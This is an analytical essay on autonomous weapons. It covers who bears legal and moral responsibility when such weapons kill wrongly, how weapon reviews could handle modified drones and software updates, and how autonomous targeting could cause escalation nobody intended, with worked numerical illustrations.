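In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The AI is working properly, understands the situation and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

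Sparrow's argument starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for each death. Otherwise, Sparrow writes, an army treats its enemies like vermin. Sparrow adds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in every war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

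The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

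Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is held responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unreliable. He argues that the comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the choice without determining it, and it is unfair to punish people for decisions they did not control.

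The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Blaming a machine makes sense only if it can be punished, and Sparrow thinks that requires its suffering to move people as human suffering does. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow doubts that anyone will ever build one.

In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to deserve punishment. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

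The argument does not apply directly to today's drones. Sparrow's machine has something like beliefs and desires and can revise them, whereas the detector on a small drone scores shapes against a threshold. He wrote in 2007 that existing weapons were still comparable to artillery, so their commanders could fairly be blamed. But even with a simple drone, a commander may be unable to foresee or prevent a particular attack, which is enough to create a legal problem.

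### Replies to Sparrow

The usual military reply to Sparrow's premise about the commander is that an officer who releases a weapon knowing it will choose its own targets is responsible for what it chooses, much as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible for whoever it bites. This is convincing if the officer knew the error rate and could have set narrower operating limits, but less so if the manufacturer overstated the weapon's reliability, because the officer may then have been as careful as anyone could be.

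In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for the weapons' actions. Consent makes the punishment less unfair to the officer, and a senior official who expects to take the blame has a reason to refuse a bad weapon. But a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it. If a general resigns after a massacre, the families have someone to blame but still don't know why their relatives died.

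Another reply is that responsibility does not require one person in control. The legal scholar Marta Bo describes many people sharing control over such a weapon, including programmers, workers who label training data, and soldiers (Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*). If a labeller marked tractors as guns, a tester left villages out of the tests and a commander ignored a warning, each deserves some blame even though none controlled the result alone. If all of them were careful, however, none of them is to blame. Bo also warns that responsibility can become so diffuse that it is "effectively erased".

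Another possible view is that no individual has to be responsible, because a state can meet the demands of justice by admitting the wrong, paying the victims and changing its practice, even if no individual was at fault. This view gives up part of what Sparrow wanted, because the families may never learn who made the decision, but it has a firm basis in existing law.

Bo is responding to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who denies that autonomous weapons create a special problem. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it to be a tank, commits no crime either. Heller argues that the gap in responsibility matters only if it is larger for autonomous weapons than for human soldiers, and he expects machines to make fewer such mistakes. Bo replies that armies have too little data on human error to make the comparison, and that they often call an attack a mistake when it resulted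 from a failure they could have fixed. Heller's argument still weakens Sparrow's conclusion, because a ban on every weapon that can kill without anyone being to blame would also cover many weapons that people aim.

### Intent and recklessness

To convict someone of attacking civilians, a prosecutor has to prove the person's state of mind. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

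Recklessness, which means foreseeing a risk and accepting it, is probably not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court (ICC). Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 of the ICC's statute as excluding recklessness and cites the court's decision in the Katanga case. Other international law is less strict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers "wilful" attacks, which the official Red Cross commentary interprets as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness.

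*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) treats an officer who recklessly sends a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets into a city as an easy case for prosecution, but the ICC might have to acquit the same officer under the narrower reading of Article 30.

Probabilities make the knowledge requirement harder to apply. Suppose each attack by an autonomous drone has a 2 per cent chance of hitting civilians. An officer who orders one attack takes a small risk, but a general who authorises 200 can be about 98 per cent sure that at least one will hit civilians (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), without knowing which. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so the general's near-certainty might not help a prosecutor. Near-certainty alone would also be a poor basis for conviction,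 because a general who authorises 200 artillery strikes can make a similar calculation.

Even a rule that accepts recklessness would leave many cases uncovered. Bo found in an earlier article, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, that most situations in which people and machines work together would not meet a lowered standard of intent either. One reason is that autonomy changes what people can know. An officer cannot consciously accept a risk without being aware of it, and someone who has heard only that a module "recognises vehicles" may not know that it performs badly in villages. This gives officers a reason not to ask about a weapon's limits. An army could remove that reason by requiring commanders to read and sign the test results before they use the weapon.

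Some commanders will know enough to foresee civilian deaths. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of a swarm that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A commander who had heard this and launched the same swarm over an inhabited village could hardly deny having foreseen that civilians would die.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the Zaporizhzhia strike exposes the responsibility gap because the Russian operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. But people also chose the petrol station, so a prosecutor could ask whether they knew it was a civilian site without establishing what the software selected there. The gap is clearer when people choose a lawful type of target and the software attacks something else.

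When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She expects future cases to be mainly about failures to supervise. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. A supervisor who sees this and has time to stop it but doesn't may be as blameworthy as someone who fires.

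A failure to stop such an attack could still be difficult to prove as a crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for failing to act seems to be limited to crimes defined by their result. The crime in Additional Protocol I is of this kind because it requires death or serious injury. The Rome Statute instead punishes the act of directing an attack at civilians, which is harder to commit by doing nothing. If jamming has cut the link to the weapon, no one can be said to have failed to stop it, so any liability would have to rest on the earlier decision to launch.

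### The limits of command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of a subordinate's crime. Crootof explains that the superior must have had effective control over the subordinate, known or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Courts developed the doctrine for officers who let their troops commit atrocities.

Command responsibility doesn't work if the subordinate is a weapon. Software cannot intend anything, so it has committed no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The commander can't discipline it and, after launch, may not be able to stop it. A general awareness that machines make mistakes probably isn't enough to make the commander liable either, because the Yugoslavia tribunal required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry".

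The doctrine still applies between people. In a legal system where recklessness is enough for a war crime, a brigade commander who recklessly launches autonomous drones into a village can be guilty, and so can a general who knows about it and does nothing. After a drone has attacked a tractor, the brigade commander knows its detector can make that mistake, so a second launch into similar farmland the next morning is much closer to recklessness than the first.

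Diplomats have tried to rule out holding the machine responsible, which is one of the options Sparrow considers. The draft text before the Geneva experts in March 2026 stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and campaigners welcomed this in Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). That statement leaves open which person is responsible.

### State responsibility and war torts

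A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Crootof argues that this rule already covers autonomous weapons, because a weapon's actions count as those of the state that uses it, whether a lawyer compares the weapon to a gun or a soldier. The state then owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or formally apologising.

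In practice, states often avoid admitting responsibility. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the launch despite data suggesting that it was no threat. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. The families had needed a government willing to pursue their claim.

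Crootof's remedy is a new category of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which someone may owe compensation even if they committed no crime. Domestic tort law grew when industrial machines began accidentally injuring large numbers of strangers, and Crootof sees autonomous weapons as a similar problem. States would be strictly liable for serious violations caused by these weapons, so they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. This would give governments a financial reason to test their weapons and restrict their use, and governments can afford compensation that an individual officer could not.

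Crootof thinks states might accept such a system because paying for a tort is less humiliating than admitting to a crime. The United States already makes voluntary payments, including about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But these payments don't show that a state would accept a duty to pay all victims, because it can choose whom to pay.

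The 2016 proposal also does not cover lawful harm. If a careful commander makes a reasonable mistake, or if the expected civilian deaths were not excessive compared with the military gain, there may be no violation to compensate. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, a later article with the same main title, therefore proposed making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. Victims would then not need to prove whether a pilot or the software chose the target. A special rule for autonomous weapons invites disputes over that question, which only the weapon's owner may be able to answer.

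No such system exists. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) concludes that in many cases international law requires states to pay the innocent civilians they kill "nothing at all". Governments instead create separate bodies for particular crises, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) notes that these bodies help politically popular groups of victims but have limited jurisdiction. War torts would probably help victims most when the responsible state already accepts legal claims against its armed forces, and least when it ignores such claims.

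### Blame on the nearest operator

In practice, the public often blames whoever was closest to the controls, although Sparrow worries that there will be nobody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this tendency after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

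Madeleine Elish uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as one of her cases. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and misleading readings convinced the operators that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Yet the plant's managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters and directed workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to an explanation that considers only those actions.

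The supervisor in the earlier example, who has too little time to check each target, is in a similar position. An inquiry could establish that the video was on the screen, the stop button worked and the supervisor did not press it. But the person who decided that one supervisor could watch 20 drones had much more control over the outcome. A law that requires human supervision without requiring enough time for it could make this kind of misplaced blame more common.

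Elish's evidence comes from civilian accidents and how the press and officials explained them, so it cannot be used to predict what a military court would do. US Central Command did not blame the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Armies may have a reason to protect operators, since soldiers who expect to be punished for a machine's errors will be reluctant to use it.

### One converted drone

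A purpose-built weapon usually has a main manufacturer that tests the whole product and a government office that receives the results, but a converted drone may have neither. In the following invented example, an army unit converts a piloted drone to attack supply trucks, and the drone kills a farmer driving a minivan through a village.

| Who | What they did | What they knew | What they did not know |
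|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sold a small general-purpose computer through a distributor | Some buyers put such computers in weapons | Who bought this one |
| Software firm | Trained the detector to recognise several types of vehicle, including minivans | It often confuses vans with military trucks in poor light | Where the unit would use it |
| Workshop | Fitted the module, switched on every vehicle type and lowered the match threshold | The drone would now attack more objects | How many of them would be civilian |
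| Drone crew | Launched the drone | The module had worked well over open country | The workshop's new settings |
| Commander | Chose the village road and a two-hour period | A few farmers still used the road | That the drone could attack minivans |

The workshop knew the settings and the commander knew the traffic on the road, and anyone who knew both could have foreseen the death. Neither the workshop nor the commander intended to kill a civilian, and it would be hard to prove that either consciously accepted the risk. But each could easily have asked the other, so this is more a case of shared fault than a true responsibility gap. Criminal law may still not cover it.

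The chip maker is furthest from the attack. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) says of the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone that weapon builders can repurpose such parts in ways that manufacturers did not anticipate. That excuse gets weaker each time a weapon containing the parts is recovered. A company that keeps selling to a distributor after learning that it supplied a drone factory knows much more than one whose product turns up in a weapon for the first time.

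The software firm bears more responsibility because it chose the types of vehicle and knew the conditions in which the detector failed. Sparrow would excuse a firm that had clearly warned its customer. Here the customer is the workshop, so a warning in the manual might never reach the commander. The firm could have shipped the module with civilian vehicles switched off and prevented users from lowering the minimum threshold.

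Unpredictability is not necessarily an excuse in civil law either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that negligence requires a foreseeable *kind* of harm, not a foreseeable sequence of events. If everyone knows that AI systems sometimes act in unexpected ways, that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. The paper is mainly about organisations that deploy AI agents, but the same reasoning undermines Sparrow's comparison between programmers and the parents of adult children. A firm that sells a target detector knows that the detector will sometimes flag the wrong object, even if nobody can predict which one.

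A post on the law blog Rethinking SLIC points out that civil claims, such as those for negligence by programmers and manufacturers, also avoid the problem of criminal intent. The criminal liability of suppliers is less settled. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) examines whether providers of AI targeting systems could be complicit in war crimes under the Rome Statute. International criminal tribunals generally try people, not companies, so the defendant would have to be an executive or engineer. The prosecutor would have to prove what that person knew about how the customer used the product. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the Geneva experts' September report for giving technology companies no responsibility.

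### When a modified weapon needs a new review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to check whether its use would be lawful. The United States is not a party to the protocol but carries out similar reviews under its own rules. A drone that passed its review as a piloted weapon raises a new legal question once software chooses its targets, even if the airframe and warhead are the same. The reviewer can no longer rely on a pilot to tell a truck from a minivan and needs evidence that the software can do it.

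In a draft definition from December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS, the Geneva expert group, described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Under this definition, the drone and the module together would be the weapon that needs a review. It would then be harder for a government to claim that the drone has already passed a review and that the module is only a computer.

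Software updates are harder because engineers may issue them every week. Whether an update needs a new legal review should depend on what it changes:

- If a pilot still picks every target and the update only helps the drone follow it more smoothly, ordinary testing should be enough.
- If the update lets the software pick targets, the drone needs a full review, as it would under the American directive.
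- If the update adds a type of target, such as minivans, reviewers need to consider when attacking that type would be lawful and how often the detector confuses it with something else.
- If engineers have only retrained the detector on new pictures of the same targets, a full review every week is impractical, but the error rate may still have changed.

For routine retraining, reviewers could approve limits in advance: a fixed list of target types, a standard set of test scenes and a maximum error rate. Engineers could then issue any update that stayed within those limits. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of objects that are not on the list, they would need to test it on about 300 such objects without a false match (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which takes minutes with recorded images. Moving the drones to a different region could still require new tests,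 even if the software stayed the same.

Weapons that keep learning after launch would undermine this approach. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification may become less certain once such a weapon meets conditions it was not tested in, and that an enemy could feed it misleading data. The reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine did not involve such weapons. An army can avoid the problem by collecting new data in the field but retraining the detector at a base, where engineers can test it before sending it back.

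Bo raises the possibility that the reviewers could be criminally responsible. She cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who argues that officials might be liable for a serious failure to determine whether a new weapon is illegal, if Article 36 places duties on individuals as well as states. Such liability would encourage reviewers to demand proper tests, but it would have no effect on a weapon that nobody submits for review.

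That is likely when units fit kits in the field. A brigade can buy modules directly, as Nemesis did, and install them in its own workshop without the defence ministry's lawyers knowing. The state is still responsible for what its soldiers do with them. But a technician who enables a type of vehicle as a target or lowers a threshold has changed the target profile, which a headquarters with legal advisers would normally decide.

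The ministry could review each kit once instead of reviewing every drone. It could approve particular combinations of module, camera and airframe, and ask the manufacturer to lock the list of target types and the minimum threshold. A workshop could then install an approved kit in an afternoon without creating an unreviewed weapon. But locked settings stop the unit from adapting quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage, and quick adaptation is one reason to have a workshop near the front.

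Some units will probably break the locks on their kits. An officer who knowingly allows this has bypassed a safeguard, which is much stronger evidence of recklessness than an error by a kit used as issued. To prove it, investigators would need to know which software and settings the drone had at launch. If the drone has exploded, they may need tamper-proof records kept elsewhere.

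## How could autonomous target selection cause escalation that nobody intended?

An autonomous weapon could widen a conflict if it attacks something by mistake and the other government believes that someone ordered the attack. Two sides' weapons could also keep firing at each other faster than people can intervene, or go on attacking after a ceasefire. Leaders with such weapons might be more tempted to strike first or take risks they would not take with human crews. These concerns rest mostly on reasoning and invented scenarios. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of escalation for years, but he said in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that there aren't really any historical examples of accidental wars.

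Each pathway in the table needs every one of its steps, so it stops if an assumption fails.

| Pathway | How it would unfold | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attack | A weapon hits the wrong target, the other government thinks someone ordered it, and that government retaliates | The owner can't quickly prove a malfunction, and the victim won't wait |
| Runaway exchange | One side's weapon fires, the other side's weapons reply automatically, and each reply draws more | Both sides let weapons fire back without approval, and each attack draws more than one reply on average |
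| Striking first | Each side fears a sudden mass attack, and in a crisis one attacks before the other can | The first strike brings a large advantage |
| Cheaper risks | Leaders send more patrols because no crew can die, close encounters multiply, and one goes wrong | The extra encounters outweigh the lower danger of each one |
| No recall | Governments agree to stop fighting, a weapon out of contact keeps attacking, and the talks collapse | The weapon can keep operating for longer than the war lasts |
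| Misread signals | One side holds back or moves forces to send a message, and the other side's weapons respond with an attack | Software acts on the enemy's movements without asking a person |

### A mistake that looks like an order

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines five crises involving the United States. In one, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian-Turkish border shoots down a Turkish military jet inside Turkish airspace with prominent politicians on board. Russia says the battery's autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned. Nobody can check this, and Turkey asks the United States, its NATO ally, to take military action.

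Leys thinks autonomy might help in this case because a possible malfunction gives Washington a reason not to retaliate: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." Leys accepts that leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible to protect their own credibility. A government that did order an attack could also falsely blame a malfunction, and the excuse will become less believable if any government does this.

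How a government interprets such an incident depends partly on how tense the situation already is. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that a neighbour's weapon will malfunction and shoot down one of the government's aircraft (all figures here are invented). In quiet times, the government puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 1 in 100,000 a day, so if it loses an aircraft, it can be about 99 per cent sure that the cause was a malfunction. In a crisis, it puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 1 in 100 a day, so the same loss looks about 91 per cent likely to be deliberate, even though the weapon is just as reliable and the wreckage is identical.

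Shared software can also make an accident look planned, because many copies of a weapon can fail in the same way at once. Scharre stresses the danger of such failures in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for CNAS, a Washington research institute. It is easy to believe that a single stray drone hit a radar across the border because of a malfunction, but if a faulty update sends twenty drones at twenty radars within an hour, it looks like the start of a war.

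Records might settle the question, but possibly too late. In another of Leys's hypothetical crises, an American autonomous aircraft identifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and attacks first. The clash destroys both machines and the logs needed to explain why each acted as it did. Even if the logs survived, the victim would have to trust that the owner hadn't altered them.

Governments have also refused to believe that attacks authorised by people were accidents. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, Iranian leaders called the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 deliberate, although Washington insisted it was a mistake. The crew of the USS Vincennes authorised the missile launch, so the case is more evidence of distrust between enemies than of the effects of autonomy.

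### Flash war and the stock market

Scharre calls a runaway exchange between autonomous weapons a "flash war", for example in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how one might begin. Two countries in a severe crisis have swarms of armed drones close together, and each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second or risk being destroyed. One swarm's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and open fire. The other swarm would then detect a real attack and fire back, and the exchange could continue from there with both swarms working as designed.

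Neither country could rehearse this encounter, because neither has access to the other's software. EFF, an American digital-rights group, considers such interactions impossible to model. Leys adds that armies have a reason to keep their weapons somewhat unpredictable, since a fully predictable weapon is easier for an enemy to defeat. Lessons from one encounter may also be out of date by the next, when both sides have newer software.

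The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined these dangers in his 2019 paper "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focuses on two features of autonomous weapons, which can act faster and can reduce human control over battlefield choices. These features don't make every weapon escalatory. Phalanx is fast and can fire without human input, but it shoots at the incoming missile, not the launcher, so the enemy loses only a missile it had already fired. Some automatic weapons instead attack the source of incoming fire, which Altmann and Sauer say blurs the line between defence and offence.

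The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to an official report that Scharre summarises, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion. Other researchers dispute the official account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. The analyses agree, however, that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

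Markets have circuit breakers, rules that automatically suspend trading when prices move too quickly. Altmann and Sauer credit them with preventing further damage in 2010, and regulators strengthened them afterwards. They work because an exchange has the authority to stop every buyer and seller at once, but no one has that authority over two countries at war. Each country could program its own weapons to pause, but the one that paused first might lose its forces.

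In Iraq in 2003, the day after the loss of the British Tornado, an American Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and both crews answered to the same command, which had no reason to let the shooting continue. If the radar and the aircraft had belonged to rival countries, each government would have had to decide whether to believe the other's explanation.

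The analogy also exaggerates how fast a war could move. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a second at almost no cost, but a weapon has to be built and then has to reach its target. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover 10 km, long enough for a person to intervene if the radio link works. A flash war is more plausible where weapons are already close together or very fast. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, is most worried about cyberspace, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons.

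Scharre expects large-scale fighting to outpace human control only after several decades, mainly because armed forces are slow to adopt new technology and learn to use it. Faster progress in AI would therefore bring this forward less than one might expect, but a long war could speed up adoption.

### A worked illustration

In an invented example, two countries' armed drone boats meet in a strait, and their weapons automatically answer each attack after 2 seconds. A supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice the exchange, work out what is happening and order a halt. By then, fifteen rounds have passed. If each attack draws *r* attacks in reply on average, one attack leads to *r*¹⁵ attacks in the fifteenth round.

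| Average replies to each attack | Attacks in the fifteenth round | All attacks, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Almost none | About 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 1.3 | About 51 | About 218 |

The exchange grows if each attack draws more than one reply on average, and dies out if it draws fewer. A faster supervisor also makes a large difference. If the supervisor stopped the boats within 10 seconds, there would be only five rounds, and at 1.3 replies per attack the fifth round would have about four attacks.

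Ammunition also limits the exchange. If the boats carried 60 weapons between them and each shot drew an average of 1.3 replies, they would run out in the eleventh round, after about 22 seconds and before either supervisor could act. The exchange would then stop unless aircraft, shore batteries or other boats joined in.

The effect of one side's settings depends on the other's. If one country's boats average 1.3 replies to each attack and the other's average 0.7, the number of attacks is multiplied by 0.91 (1.3 × 0.7) every two rounds, and the exchange dies out. With averages of 1.3 and 0.9, the product is 1.17 and the exchange grows. Strong enough restraint by one side can therefore stop escalation, though that side may lose more boats. In such cases, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is too pessimistic when it argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is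 a way to halt it on all sides.

Chance also affects whether an exchange escalates. If the number of replies varies randomly around an average of 1.3 (following a Poisson distribution) and ammunition is unlimited, about 58 per cent of exchanges still die out by themselves. Three incidents in a row would end this way about one time in five, and a navy that saw this might wrongly conclude that its settings were safe.

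### Pressure to strike first

Crisis stability is high when neither side gains by attacking first. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous swarms to weaken it, because swarms keep soldiers out of danger, can be cheap, and can attack from many directions at once. They accept that none of these features is radically new, but argue that the combination creates a strong incentive to attack first.

Fear can create the same incentive in a country that would prefer peace. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) argues that a government facing weapons that act at machine speed may strike early to avoid fighting from a much weaker position later. Once a war has begun, fear of a rapid defeat could also lead to earlier escalation. Horowitz similarly argues in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can help a country win faster but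 can also make it lose faster.

A simple calculation shows how this fear can give a country a reason to strike first. Suppose the country loses 20 units if it strikes first, 50 if the enemy does, and nothing if neither attacks. If the enemy will attack with probability *p*, a country that waits loses 50*p* on average, so striking first looks better once *p* is above 40 per cent. If autonomous swarms raise the loss from an enemy first strike to 100, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side has more reason to expect an attack once it knows that the other's threshold has fallen.

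The argument depends on the assumption that a swarm's first strike would be devastating. Altmann and Sauer say that very small drones can carry at most a few hundred grams and might need a larger aircraft to bring them near their targets. They would have to hit something vulnerable, such as a political leader or an antenna. Fear of a first strike would be greatest if a swarm seemed able to disable nuclear forces.

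Drones can also make surprise attacks harder. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that troops in Ukraine cannot gather for an assault without drones detecting them, which has helped keep the front static. Better surveillance might therefore reduce the temptation to strike first with an army, though it would do less to reveal drones hidden in trucks or shipping containers.

### The political cost of sending machines

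In another of Leys's crises, a Chinese drone starts to harass an American F-35 that is flying with four autonomous aircraft over disputed islands in the South China Sea. The software on one of the autonomous aircraft classifies the F-35 as in danger. The aircraft is too close to fire, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols.

Leys expects the loss of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) to cause less public anger than the death of a pilot, because "destroyed AWS do not have grieving families". War games also suggest that governments retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crew. But leaders who have less to fear from an incident may send patrols they would otherwise have kept home. Leys concludes that such crises may become more likely but less dangerous. If there were four times as many encounters, each a third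 as likely to escalate, the overall risk would rise by a third.

Having no crew at risk can also make the other side more willing to attack. The Forge calls this a moral hazard, meaning that people take greater risks when they don't bear the consequences. A commander who would not fire at a pilot may be willing to fire at a drone, and may misjudge how its owner will respond.

Leys also imagines a dictatorship that is attacking protesters and whose air defences can shoot down crewed aircraft and slower drones. Stealthy autonomous aircraft could get past these defences, so an American president could threaten air strikes without risking pilots. Leys suggests that carrying out this threat could make other American commitments more believable. Altmann and Sauer consider the lower risk to pilots a danger, because it makes using force easier.

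But autonomy may not add much to this effect. Leys notes that stealth bombers and remotely piloted drones already let the United States retaliate with little risk to its soldiers. Autonomous weapons would make the largest difference where jamming or air defences keep remotely piloted drones from operating.

### Weapons nobody can call back

In the Leys scenario where an American aircraft attacks a Chinese radar, the conflict grows into a war. The United States orders a few stealthy autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese navy ship they meet in the South China Sea. The two countries then destroy much of each other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but a submersible that cannot receive the news sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't call the submersibles off, and China ends the talks.

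Leys draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a threat works only if it comes with a believable promise to stop when the other side complies. A government that can't recall its weapons can't make that promise. It could tell the enemy where the weapons are so that ships can avoid the area, but that would also reveal how to find and destroy the weapons.

This pathway applies only to weapons that can operate for a long time. A small drone runs out of battery within an hour, so it can't break a ceasefire that takes effect the next morning. Sea mines have posed this problem for more than a century, and the Hague Convention of 1907 requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A submersible could carry a similar timer, but a timer that disarmed it after three days would make it useless for a two-week patrol.

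### Signals that software may misread

Governments at war often communicate through what their forces do. A pause in bombing can be an offer to talk, and moving ships closer can be a warning. RAND argues that a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a pause as a chance to attack, and might mistake a show of resolve for preparation to strike.

In Scharre's example, a government tells its officers that they may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war. The order is vague, but officers understand its purpose and can adapt it to what happens. Software may not be able to do that, so a programmer has to turn the order into conditions, such as how close an aircraft may come before the weapon fires. An enemy pilot who doesn't know those conditions may violate them by accident.

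Autonomous weapons can also make it hard for an enemy to recognize restraint. If a swarm stops firing, the enemy may not know whether someone ordered it to stop, it ran out of ammunition, or its software failed. An order to stop may give the enemy a reason to stop firing too, while a temporary failure may look like the best moment to attack.

In Leys's remaining crisis, Congress proposes replacing American soldiers on the border between North and South Korea with autonomous sentries. The soldiers are too few to stop an invasion, but Schelling argued that such troops deter an attack because their deaths would force their government to respond. Losing machines would not force a response, so South Korea might doubt the American commitment and build its own nuclear weapons.

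The United States could restore its guarantee to South Korea by programming its weapons to cut off contact with US commanders and strike automatically if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. South Korea could then rely on the response. But a computer fault or a large military exercise might trigger the attack, and nobody could cancel it.

### Why autonomy might reduce escalation

According to Altmann and Sauer, supporters of autonomous weapons argue that an owner can set a drone to delay returning fire because it has no crew to protect. In the illustration, making the boats wait for a second attack before replying would lower the average number of replies, perhaps to less than one. The owner would have to accept losing some boats, which is easier with cheap drones than with a crewed warship, but harder if the enemy's first attack could destroy the whole fleet.

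Political leaders also still decide whether to go to war. Even if two groups of drone boats destroyed each other in 22 seconds, the governments might have hours or days to decide what to do next. Horowitz (2026) makes this argument more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Leaders don't like to limit their own options, and armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, so both have reasons not to delegate decisions that could start a war. The article is mainly about nuclear weapons, where the case for caution is strongest. Commanders may be more willing to delegate the use of a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

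A government that is formally free to choose its response may have little real choice once an incident has killed people and the public demands revenge. Scharre compares a crisis to a slippery slope on which rival leaders drag each other down without knowing where the edge is, and fears that autonomous weapons would make the slope slipperier. On this account, the weapons could leave leaders with fewer acceptable ways to avoid war, even though the machines would not start it themselves.

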